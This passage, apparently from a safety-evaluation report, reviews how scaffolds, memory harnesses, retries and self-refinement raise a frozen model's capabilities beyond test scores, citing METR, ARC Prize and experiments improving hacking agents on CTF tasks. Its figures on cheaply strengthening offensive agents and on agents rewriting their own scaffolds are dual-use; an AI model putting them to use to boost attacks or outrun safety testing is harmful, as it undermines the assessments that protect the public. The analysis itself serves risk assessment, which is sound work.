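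Few estimates cover agents that learn while their model stays frozen, although this is the case that matters most. The study describes Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft and saves working code to a skill library, and Reflexion, which writes down why an attempt failed and reads the note before trying again. It gives no multiple for either. A language model without scaffolding cannot play Minecraft at any size, so no amount of training compute (C′) would match Voyager's performance. LATS, which searches through possible actions and reflects on failures, is the only such scaffold with a figure. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat plain GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, so the gain was equivalent to more than 10 times the training compute, if outside guesses about the two models' compute are right.

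The study's entry for "memory retrieval", with a gain above 43, is for a model fine-tuned to look up similar passages in a large database while predicting text. It is not an estimate of agent memory. The gain came from a single dataset, and there was almost none on two others.

### Turning the estimates into a forecast

The size of the allowance depends on how fast gains arrive after the test. Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024) tried to estimate that rate for SaferAI, an organisation working on quantitative risk assessment, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They wanted to know how much more dangerous a model becomes if its weights are public or stolen and other people keep improving the systems built on it. They published an unfinished draft as context for experiments they hoped to run.

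They listed techniques by date, from May 2020 to October 2023, and scaled each published gain down to its value on an "average task". For example, WebGPT, a model fine-tuned to use a web browser, helps mostly with answering questions. They estimated its gain on question answering at 20, judged it two-fifths as useful across all the kinds of task they cared about, and recorded a gain of 8.

Then they allowed for overlap between techniques by raising a technique's gain to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying. The text-lookup method has an average gain of 2 but does much the same job as WebGPT, so they gave it a power of 0.2. This raised the total for tools from 8 to about 9, instead of the 16 that full credit would have given. By October 2023 the totals were 16 for tools, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding, 161 for solution choice and 169 for data.

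To combine the five, they sorted them from largest to smallest and used this formula:

Total = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴), with M = 0.6

The formula counts the largest of the five totals in full and gives each smaller one less weight. It produces about 45,000, whereas multiplying them all together would give about 860 million. The combined gain rises about tenfold a year.

Lifland and colleagues call M arbitrary. They thought values from 0.3 to 0.8 were defensible, which give growth of 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly 4-fold to 40-fold. This range leaves out errors in the individual gains and in the powers, many of which are also guesses, so the real uncertainty is wider. They asked readers not to take the central figure too seriously and concluded that the data were insufficient.

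They expected the known biases in their trend to roughly cancel. Newer techniques also use more compute at run time, which makes the trend too steep, but the trend also omits techniques they could not quantify, which makes it too shallow. They worried more about diminishing returns, because the data come from a succession of models and might not show a slowdown on any one of them. For instance, they doubted that any enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. If none can, GPT-2's gain on that task is below 10,000. Their formula gives 45,000 for an average task, so it probably ignores some limits of this kind.

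Tenfold also seems too high compared with Lifland's best guess for software progress as a whole, which is about 6.3-fold a year in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*. If that guess includes enhancements as well as better training methods, enhancements alone should not be growing faster.

### How the multiples compare with a fourfold interval and a sixfold buffer

The allowance need not cover techniques a tester already uses, because the score includes their benefit. So although most of the techniques in the 2023 study have gains above 5, this does not by itself show that a sixfold buffer is too small. The step-by-step verifier is a fairer guide because its gain of 8 came on top of an existing method, about 19 months after the original verifier was published. That is nearly fourfold a year, on maths problems.

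The table shows how long a given distance would last if gains grew steadily. The rates are the 4-fold, 10-fold and 40-fold gains in the 2024 forecast and a threefold yearly gain that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions as a purported figure. Anthropic's interval between tests was fourfold and its buffer was sixfold. The factor of 1.5 is how much of that buffer could remain if a developer kept training until the next test was due.

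| Assumed growth per year | Gain in six months | Fourfold used up after | Sixfold used up after | Factor of 1.5 used up after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7 | 15 months | 20 months | 4 months |
| 4-fold | 2.0 | 12 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 7 months | 9 months | 2 months |
| 40-fold | 6.3 | 5 months | 6 months | 1 month |

A full sixfold buffer would last the six months between tests at every growth rate except the fastest, at which it would run out just before the next test. A model with a buffer of only 1.5 times left would use it up within about four months, even at the slowest rate. Anthropic's quarterly tests would have detected this in time only if gains grew about fivefold a year or less.

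Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses, with large error bars, that ten times the effective compute adds about one standard deviation of human skill. On that guess, a sixfold gain would take someone of median skill past about 78 per cent of their peers. Another method in the same post gives two to six standard deviations for each tenfold rise in training compute. At the low end of that range, a sixfold gain would take the same person past about 94 per cent.

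### Where the comparison breaks down

The yearly rates could be much too high or somewhat too low, depending on how enhancements combine. Davidson and colleagues suspect strong diminishing returns but had too few combined results to check. In one of their cases, developers made six changes one after another to the coding system AlphaCode. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7 to 12.2 per cent, though three of the changes lowered the score slightly. Lifland and colleagues found a case that points the other way. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, LATS had a gain of about 400 and a simpler scaffold called ReAct about 4. Together they reached about 1,850, more than the product of the two. The HotpotQA gains all rest on a scaling line drawn through two models, so they are weak evidence that scaffolds combine well in general.

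Gains also vary widely between tasks. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use several tools, had a gain above 20 on factual and maths questions, above 7 on question answering, and none on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Gains from newer scaffolds vary too. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) compared scaffolds around GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,900 test items. The strongest ones turned regularities in the benchmark into explicit rules and solvers, which may not help at all on a task without those regularities. An average over published benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to the gain on any one dangerous capability. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their method does best.

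The most serious problem is estimating the scaling curve, which is how scores on the task rise with training compute. For dangerous tasks, there may be few models to compare, and their scores may be close to zero. Suppose a model solves 2 of 100 hacking tasks, a model trained with ten times the compute solves 4, and a scaffold lets the smaller model solve 10. The extra compute added 2 tasks and the scaffold added 8, so the scaffold's gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(8/2), or 10,000. If the larger model had happened to solve 6, the gain would be 10^(8/4), or 100. Luck on two tasks changes the estimate a hundredfold, even though the scaffolded agent is equally dangerous in both cases.

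A compute equivalent may not exist. Lifland and colleagues give the example of tasks that require acting on the internet, where a much larger model without access would struggle to beat GPT-4 with it. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) studies whether a model can absorb the benefit of a scaffold through training, and finds that extra compute can sometimes substitute for the scaffold. Models of the same size as the scaffolded one stayed below it, but larger models, or ones that reasoned at greater length, could narrow or close the gap. The paper also proves that a scaffold that carries out a search can do things that no model answering after little reasoning can. The proof assumes that NL ⊄ TC⁰, an unproven but widely believed conjecture that some search problems are too hard for circuits of fixed depth.

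### Work since the forecast

Davidson and colleagues warned that a technique's gain might change with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) accounts for this by replacing the single number with a function f(C), where a new training method using C/f(C) compute matches the old one using C. A gain measured on a small model is then weak evidence of the gain on a large one unless someone has measured f at both sizes. The paper applies this to training methods, not to scaffolds.

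Converting capability into compute is very imprecise, even for whole models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one capability scale and estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed level falls. The direct estimates range from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) tested six methods on past data. One that did well projects a model's Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, forward in time and predicts benchmark scores from it. It makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, which helps an assessor who doubts that testers tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. But it forecasts the best model available at each date, so its trend includes gains from new models and would overstate what a frozen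 model could gain.

In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI conclude that safety decisions cannot yet rest on forecasts of this kind. They consider gains from extra compute at run time the most predictable, because researchers are starting to find scaling laws for them. They consider gains from scaffolds harder to extrapolate. As evidence of how large such gains can be, they still cite the 2023 study, including a thousandfold gain from specialised data. The closest match for that figure in the 2023 study is the maths fine-tuning result, which is one of the study's least reliable.

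These estimates largely leave out self-improvement. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* points out that enhancements are well suited to rapid self-modification, because an agent can change its own prompts or code without waiting for a new training run. The 2023 study includes a model that writes its own training puzzles, but it gives no multiple for an agent that rewrites its scaffold. If such agents speed up the search for enhancements, extrapolating the trend from 2020 to 2023, when people devised most enhancements, will underestimate later gains.

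Despite these weaknesses, reviewers still ask developers for numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework a score of 25 per cent for how it accounts for post-training enhancements, because the framework acknowledged the uncertainty without stating its size. The reviewers suggested forecasting exercises and an explicit buffer.

None of the works from 2025 and 2026 described here compares the 2024 forecast with what a frozen model went on to gain. Lifland and colleagues had proposed making this comparison by keeping the model fixed, running it on each benchmark with many combinations of enhancements, and tracking the raw scores. They expected this to be simple in principle but awkward in practice. A fixed baseline matters because the measured gain depends on it. In their data, GPT-4 scored 94.4 per cent on HumanEval with LATS, while four papers that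 tested it without a scaffold reported 67, 80, 82 and 87 per cent. The scaffold therefore added about 7 to 27 points, depending on which paper's score is the baseline.

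## Evaluators' experiments with one model and several scaffolds

Evaluators have run smaller versions of the comparison that Lifland and colleagues proposed, giving one model the same tasks in two or more scaffolds. The results vary widely. METR found in 2024, and again in 2026, that better scaffolds added little. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, found that a change of scaffold raised one model's score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. The gain from a better scaffold seems to depend mostly on the kind of task and on how good the weaker scaffold was, so an assessor needs to know both before using either result in another assessment.

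### METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4

METR wanted a rough estimate of how much a modest amount of extra work could improve an agent after its assessment. Its test had 195 tasks in 12 families, such as building a simple web server from a specification, fixing a faulty server, and making rough numerical estimates without the internet. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents.

The researchers built four scaffolds of increasing complexity:

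- The basic scaffold let the model run Bash and Python commands, which it wrote out as plain text.
- The chat scaffold used OpenAI's own message format and its built-in way of calling tools.
- The third scaffold added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing the web and reading images.
- The fourth added the second model that chooses among eight proposed actions, which METR trained on 8,947 human ratings.

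Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). METR intended this to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need, and the agents' success rates stopped rising within it. UK AISI points out that a score still rising when the budget runs out is only a lower bound.

OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5 to 30 per cent, which METR measured by keeping the basic scaffold and replacing the raw version of GPT-4 with its June 2023 release. Changing the scaffold while keeping that release raised the rate to 38 per cent. Only these last 8 points are a gain for a frozen model, and they could be due to chance, since the 30 and 38 per cent rates each had a margin of error of 6 points. Moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 inside the fourth scaffold helped about as much as OpenAI's post-training did.

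METR also tried two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct. ReAct is a simple loop of acting and looking at the result. With the same model, both scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold. METR concluded that small differences in prompts or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse by accident.

They gave two reasons why their estimates could be too high. First, they had dropped some task families in which an early agent solved nothing. Second, they had spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, so its 5 per cent was probably too low. That would exaggerate the gain from post-training but would not affect the 8 points.

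The estimates could also be too low. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, and it skipped some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning on human demonstrations. These omissions matter less for a frozen model. More importantly, METR's tasks did not focus on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 on work closer to METR's tasks than to planning an attack, for example, and easy improvements may remain in areas where a developer has trained a model less. METR expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

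The experiment has little bearing on memory across attempts, because METR left out Reflexion and LATS. Both need several submissions with feedback on each, which METR's tasks did not allow. The 8-point gain is therefore for an agent that starts every task fresh and gets one chance at it. Someone trying to break into a server can usually try more than once and learn from each error message.

### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

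By 2026 the obvious objection to METR's measurements was that companies had put far more work into their coding agents than METR had put into its scaffolds. Anthropic has tuned Claude Code for its own models, and OpenAI has done the same with Codex. The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in practical use came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's scaffold is almost certainly worse. A METR researcher replied in the comments that METR had tested both products.

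METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes the latest of these tests. METR had already measured time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and for GPT-5 in Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each step, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. Preliminary measurements suggested that each model had been tested in whichever of METR's two scaffolds worked better for it. A METR researcher then measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the same suite of tasks.

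The researcher took some care not to handicap the commercial products. The agents received messages about how much of their token budget remained, and the software retried requests that timed out. Where Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's scaffold on a task, the researcher checked the transcripts for technical faults. The researcher also rescored answers that had failed only because of a stray space or line break.

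METR compared the horizons with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, about as often as it lost. Codex beat METR's own scaffold, Triframe, in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

A shortage of tokens does not seem to explain the result. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million, so the researcher repeated the run with 32 million, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

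The transcripts suggest a better explanation. People mostly use these products interactively and correct the agent's mistakes as they go, but METR's tasks leave the agent alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task it had a limited number of queries and used most of them in a script that didn't print the answers.

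The researcher thought that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, might bring moderate gains. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 tuned for OpenAI's product, might also have done better in Codex, though the researcher doubted that using it would more than double the horizon. A doubling would still matter for an allowance, since METR's example agent needs about 2.2 doublings to get from 1.7 hours to an 8-hour threshold.

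Earlier checks with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also found no major improvements over METR's scaffolds. So there is reasonable evidence that, up to early 2026, commercial coding agents did not offer a large gain over those scaffolds on METR's tasks. Repeating the test on newer models would be less informative, because METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded task suite as nearly saturated, which leaves a better scaffold little room to raise scores.

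### Two harnesses for the same games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses one action at a time. It gets no instructions or stated goal, so it has to work out the rules by playing, and later levels build on what it learned in earlier ones.

The score rewards finishing levels in few actions. If a human baseline player needs h actions to finish a level and the agent needs a, the agent earns (h/a)² for that level, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent. Later levels count for more, so an agent that clears only the first three levels of a five-level game at human efficiency gets 40 per cent for the game. A higher score can therefore come from clearing more levels, using fewer actions, or both.

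ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives results for the same model in two harnesses on private games. The harnesses differ in what the model can remember during a game.

The Standard harness sends the model a plain-text record of the game and the model's earlier replies, but not the private reasoning behind them. When the record gets too long, the harness drops the oldest part. The model can write notes in its replies, but it has to choose what to keep before it is clear what will be needed later.

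The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It sends the model's private reasoning back with each new request, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation gets too long, the harness uses compaction, which replaces the older part with a summary.

ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

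| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Provider Adapter score (%) | Gap in points | Standard cost (thousand dollars) | Provider Adapter cost (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
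| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7 and 99.9 come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between the two harnesses ranges from 35.9 points at maximum effort to 80.5 at low effort. The model did better with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The better harness was also cheaper at every setting, which is unusual, because most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed cost more to run. The true gap could be larger than the table shows, since a score of 99.9 per cent leaves almost no room for improvement.

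ARC Prize uses the Standard result to compare models because every provider's model gets the same minimal interface. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve a game, so a difference between two models' scores reflects the models and not their makers' software. ARC Prize also believes a future general intelligence should be able to manage under these conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter score separately, to measure how well a model performs with the memory features its provider designed for it. Its policy is to publish both results with clear labels.

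According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the older model's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

For a danger assessment, though, the Provider Adapter score is more useful, because someone who wants to misuse a model will choose whatever software works best, whether or not other models had the same help. TNW notes that any developer can call the features the adapter uses. An assessor who reported only 62.7 would have missed a gain that was available on the day of the test, so the difference belongs to the part of the elicitation gap that better testing can close.

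### Which part of the harness makes the difference

OpenAI had raised this issue before Astra came out. Its paper *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on retained reasoning and compaction for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's explanation is that, without its earlier reasoning, the model had to work out each game afresh at every move. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the explanation is plausible and the settings are the ones it uses in its own products.

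It reported only the combined effect of the two settings. In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) tried to separate their effects by running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games and changing one part of the harness at a time.

| Version of the harness | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Standard: drops old turns, invites the model to keep notes | 9.2 |
| Summarises old turns instead of dropping them, still invites notes | 63.1 |
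| Summarises old turns, no invitation to keep notes | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter: summarises and returns the private reasoning, no invitation | 71.8 |

Summarising old turns while still inviting the model to take notes closed 86 per cent of the gap between the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, without access to the provider's private reasoning. If this result holds up, most of the gain came from changes any competent programmer could make.

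Lencevicius acknowledges that these estimates are uncertain. Each version had one counted run per game, and two runs of the Standard harness on the same game scored 58 and 18. Counting a different run of one game lowers the estimated contribution of the private reasoning from 57 to 35 per cent of the gap. He also chose games on which the Provider Adapter was already known to help, so the average effect over all the games is probably smaller.

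His second experiment explains the effect more clearly. He built short artificial tasks in which the agent learns a fact early and needs it later to choose among ten options. The agent can look the fact up again in some versions but not in others. He then cut the agent's record so that it no longer contained the fact. When GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, could look the fact up again, it did so and got all 200 episodes right. When it could not, it got 15 right, which is no better than guessing. Claude Haiku 5.5 got all 200 right when it could look the fact up and none when it could not.

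Forgetting a fact did not reduce an agent's success when the fact was still available somewhere, and only took some extra effort to overcome. This may explain much of the disagreement between METR and ARC Prize. A programming agent can reopen the files that hold its work, so a simple scaffold loses little. In a puzzle game, the agent knows the rules only from what it inferred from earlier moves, and once the harness discards those inferences, the agent has to repeat the exploration.

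Neither harness carries anything from one game to the next. The Provider Adapter preserves memory within a single long task, so its gain is not a direct estimate of what an agent would gain from months of stored experience.

### How much headroom scaffolds leave

Some researchers expect scaffolds to matter less as models improve, because developers train models on long tasks with tools and the models learn to plan and recover from mistakes by themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which outside researchers first wrapped around GPT-3 and OpenAI later built into its o1 model. The foundation expects the best general ideas from scaffold research to be built into models in the same way.

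Results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for an agent to repair, fit this view. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6 and 53.6 per cent of the faults, depending on the scaffold. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2 to 77.6 per cent. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites about 74 per cent for mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, but treats as a hypothesis the idea that strong models need little scaffolding.

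Some of this narrowing occurs because a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to improve. Comparing failure rates allows for this. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best scaffold produced about 30 per cent fewer failures than the worst, and with the Opus models about 16 per cent fewer. By this measure the effect shrank by roughly half, much less than the raw points suggest. The Opus range mixes two models, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of scaffolds alone.

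There is also plenty of evidence that the choice of scaffold matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results from HAL, a leaderboard for agents, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in SWE-agent, a programming scaffold, and 34 per cent in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46 and 12 per cent. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports differences between scaffolds of up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5 per cent better in Anthropic's own agent kit than in the benchmark's general scaffold, which conflicts with METR's finding for the same model, although the *AgencyBench* comparison used only 10 scenarios.

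Large gaps like these often show how badly a poor scaffold can perform, not how much a good one could still improve. Suppose the threshold is 75 per cent on the HAL tasks. A tester using Sonnet 4.5 with the general scaffold would measure 34 per cent and believe the model was 41 points below the threshold, while a tester using SWE-agent would measure 68 per cent, only 7 points below. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, but the first tester needs a much larger allowance to cover an ordinary mistake in testing. METR's finding of a small difference is unsurprising, because it compared its own well-tested scaffolds with well-funded commercial ones.

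Choosing a good scaffold is hard because the best one changes with the task. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on 15 simulated retail customer-service tasks. A ReAct scaffold was the worst of four for all three models, though METR's ReAct scaffold worked well with Opus 4.5. The largest gap was 4 tasks out of 15, with a single trial each, so chance could explain some of it.

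Testers who use only the best scaffold can still underestimate what a model can do. *ReCreate* (2026) ran one model in five human-designed scaffolds. The model solved 147 issues with the best scaffold and 184 across all five, but only 52 issues were solved with every scaffold. An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked could run all five and keep the successes. Some of the extra 37 may be due to luck, since five attempts with the same scaffold would also solve more issues than one. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) offers some evidence that scaffolds change how models work. On the CORE-Bench benchmark, Opus 4.5 looked at images in 3 per cent of cases in Claude Code and 62 per cent in another scaffold.

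A more direct test would compare weak and strong models in the same set of scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) preregistered the prediction that frontier models would show smaller gaps between scaffolds than mid-tier models on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants. *Mingbird* (2026) reports that in a GAIA comparison by Starace, covering three scaffolds and five models, the largest gap within one model was 28 points. That maximum alone doesn't show whether the prediction holds, because it could come from any of the five models.

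The strongest evidence of headroom in current models comes from scaffolds that people designed for ARC-AGI-3. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, report that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 38.3 on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, and 100 in harnesses that people had refined for the benchmark. OpenAI's starting figure for the same games was 13.3, so the frozen model's score ranged from 13.3 to 100 depending on the software around it.

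Some of the last jump probably comes from the designers' knowledge of the games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes harnesses that researchers built while looking at three public games and then tried on the others. One raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. ARC Prize therefore does not count public scores as official, and it showed the problem by releasing a harness that gets 100 per cent by replaying human moves. The same caution applies to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, in which a software vendor reports its own result for Claude Opus 5 on 25 games and compares it with an official score of 30.16 per cent from a different set of games.

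Although a purpose-built harness is for this reason a poor measure of general intelligence, it gives a fair idea of what a determined attacker could get from a model on a chosen target. An attacker needs the agent to work on only one kind of system and can build the scaffold for that system. ARC Prize's objection to such harnesses is therefore a reason for assessors to include them, at least for the few tasks that matter most.

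On the evidence so far, a tester can expect small gains from new scaffolds when the task resembles ordinary programming, the agent can reread its files, and the tester has already tried more than one good scaffold. Gains can be very large when a task runs for a long time, when the agent must remember what it worked out earlier, or when someone has designed tools for that specific problem. METR's 2024 warning still matters because developers have strong commercial reasons to train their models on programming and few to train them on making weapons. The small gains METR measured come mostly from the kind of work where training has left the least for a scaffold to add.

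## Experiments on hacking tasks with a limited budget for improvement

Hacking is the easiest to check of the dangerous capabilities that METR's tasks did not focus on. The usual test is a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, in which an agent has to exploit a deliberate weakness in a program or server to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. A computer can check the flag immediately, which makes the tests easy to repeat. This also helps an attacker, who knows after every try whether the agent succeeded.

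### Eight GPU-hours on InterCode CTF

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much someone with little money could improve a hacking agent without outside help. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a fairly small programming model that Alibaba had published the year before, and took their tasks from InterCode CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level challenges. They dropped 10 faulty tasks, kept 36 for the final test and left the rest for practice. The budget was 8 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, which they priced at under $36.

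The unimproved agent, limited to 20 rounds of acting and reading the result, solved 58 per cent of the test tasks on a single try. Within the budget, the best method raised this success rate by more than 40 per cent in relative terms, or at least 23 percentage points, to 81 per cent or more.

An attacker gets the full gain only by retrying from a clean state. Someone who has copied a program to their own machine can restart it after every failure, so Wei and colleagues count such a task as solved if any of several tries succeeds. A live server may lock the attacker out or alert its owner after one failure, so for tasks of that kind they count only the first try.

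They allowed five kinds of improvement, four of which leave the weights frozen:

- Repeated sampling runs the same agent again from the start.
- Longer attempts give the agent more rounds before it has to stop.
- In prompt refinement, the same model reads the record of a failed try and writes short advice on what to stop doing and what to attempt, which the software adds to the instructions for the next try.
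- In workflow refinement, the same model rewrites the code that controls each step of the agent, after seeing earlier versions and their scores on the practice tasks.
- Self-training continues the model's training on its own successful attempts, so it changes the weights.

The paper's appendix gives the number of test tasks each method left unsolved and an estimate of each method's cost. The table combines these figures. They are rough, and the two averages for the unimproved agent differ by about one task.

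| Method | Weights | Solved before, of 36 | Solved after | Gain in points | GPU-hours | Points per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten clean tries | Frozen | 20.9 | 29.0 | 22 | 2.4 or more | Up to 9 |
| Ten tries with prompt refinement | Frozen | 19.8 | 29.3 | 26 | 5.3 or more | Up to 5 |
| 30 rounds per try, up from 20 | Frozen | 19.8 | 20.9 | 3 | Under 2.5 | Over 1 |
| Workflow refinement, second version | Frozen | 19.8 | 22.8 | 8 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
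| Self-training, five passes over the data | Changed | 19.8 | 19.2 | −2 | 7.1 | None |

Most of the gain came from trying again. After ten tries, the agent that refined its approach by reading its own advice had solved 0.3 more tasks than the agent that started fresh each time, and its lead never exceeded 0.9 tasks, or about 2 points. The comparison may be slightly unfair to refinement, which began from a worse first try. Wei and colleagues found that refinement did best when they used the whole budget, which allows 33 plain tries or at most 15 refined ones. But the extra benefit of learning from failure seems small here. The advice applied only to the task that produced it, so the experiment doesn't measure what an agent would gain by carrying lessons from one target to another.

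The evidence on self-training conflicts. The researchers trained the model on 33 successful attempts at the practice tasks and report that it then beat the original on the test tasks at every number of tries, but according to their appendix it failed slightly more tasks per run. Training for ten passes also made its answers less varied, which matters when an attacker can retry. Whichever result is right, self-training used most of the budget and left enough for only about three more tries.

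### Noise in the workflow search

Workflow refinement most resembles an agent improving itself, and its results are the hardest to interpret. The search is guided only by the share of practice tasks that each new workflow solves on a single try. That share varies between identical runs, so a workflow can score well by luck, and the next round builds on it. Wei and colleagues averaged five runs of each workflow, but the scores still varied widely around an upward trend.

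They also report the best average among the workflows found so far, which tends to overstate the gains from a noisy search. Suppose nine workflows all truly solve 60 per cent of the tasks, and each measured average is typically off by 3 points. The best of the nine will then appear to solve about 64 per cent, even though none is better than the others. The separate test tasks reduce this bias. On those tasks, the ninth version failed 13.4 on average and the second failed 13.2, so seven more rounds and about 14 GPU-hours brought no further gain.

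Some of the improvement also came from repairing a weak scaffold. The unimproved agent failed about 16 tasks per run, and in nearly 3 of them the software could not read its output. Both workflows in the appendix eliminated these errors. METR's guidelines call for testers to fix such failures before recording a score, so a careful assessment should already have included that part of the gain.

Raising the limit from 10 rounds to 30 added 10 points on InterCode CTF, but only about 1 point each on Cybench and NYU CTF, two harder benchmarks where the agent failed more than nine tasks in ten. The researchers report no comparable figures for prompt refinement on the two harder benchmarks. An agent that fails nearly every task seems to gain little from longer attempts, at least with a model of this size.

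### Earlier scores on the same kinds of test

Wei and colleagues had a baseline for the same model, which earlier comparisons often lacked. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) describes this problem in research on hacking agents. A new scaffold may get a high score while running a stronger model than earlier systems did, and without a plain agent on the same model, nobody can tell whether the scaffold or the model made the difference.

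The best-known case does have such a baseline. CyberSecEval 2, which Meta published in April 2024, concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt hacking. Its tests gave the model a program's source code and asked for an input that would break it, with no tools and no room for written reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, ran the same tests in a scaffold called Naptime, which gave the model a code browser, Python, a debugger and an automatic check on its answers. The top score on the buffer overflow tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00, which is the source of the "up to 20-fold" figure that Shah and colleagues cite. The top score on the advanced memory corruption tests rose from 0.24 to 0.76.

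The 0.05 and the 1.00 are both GPT-4 Turbo's scores, but the 1.00 allows at least ten tries. The 0.24 on memory corruption came from a different model; GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper. Glazunov and Brand also found that some of the memory corruption programs had an easy, unintended way to crash, so they reran the tests without it. The table gives their own scores for unchanged models. All four columns of the memory corruption rows use the corrected tests and a more reliable way of detecting crashes.

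| Tests and model | Original prompt, 1 try | Original prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

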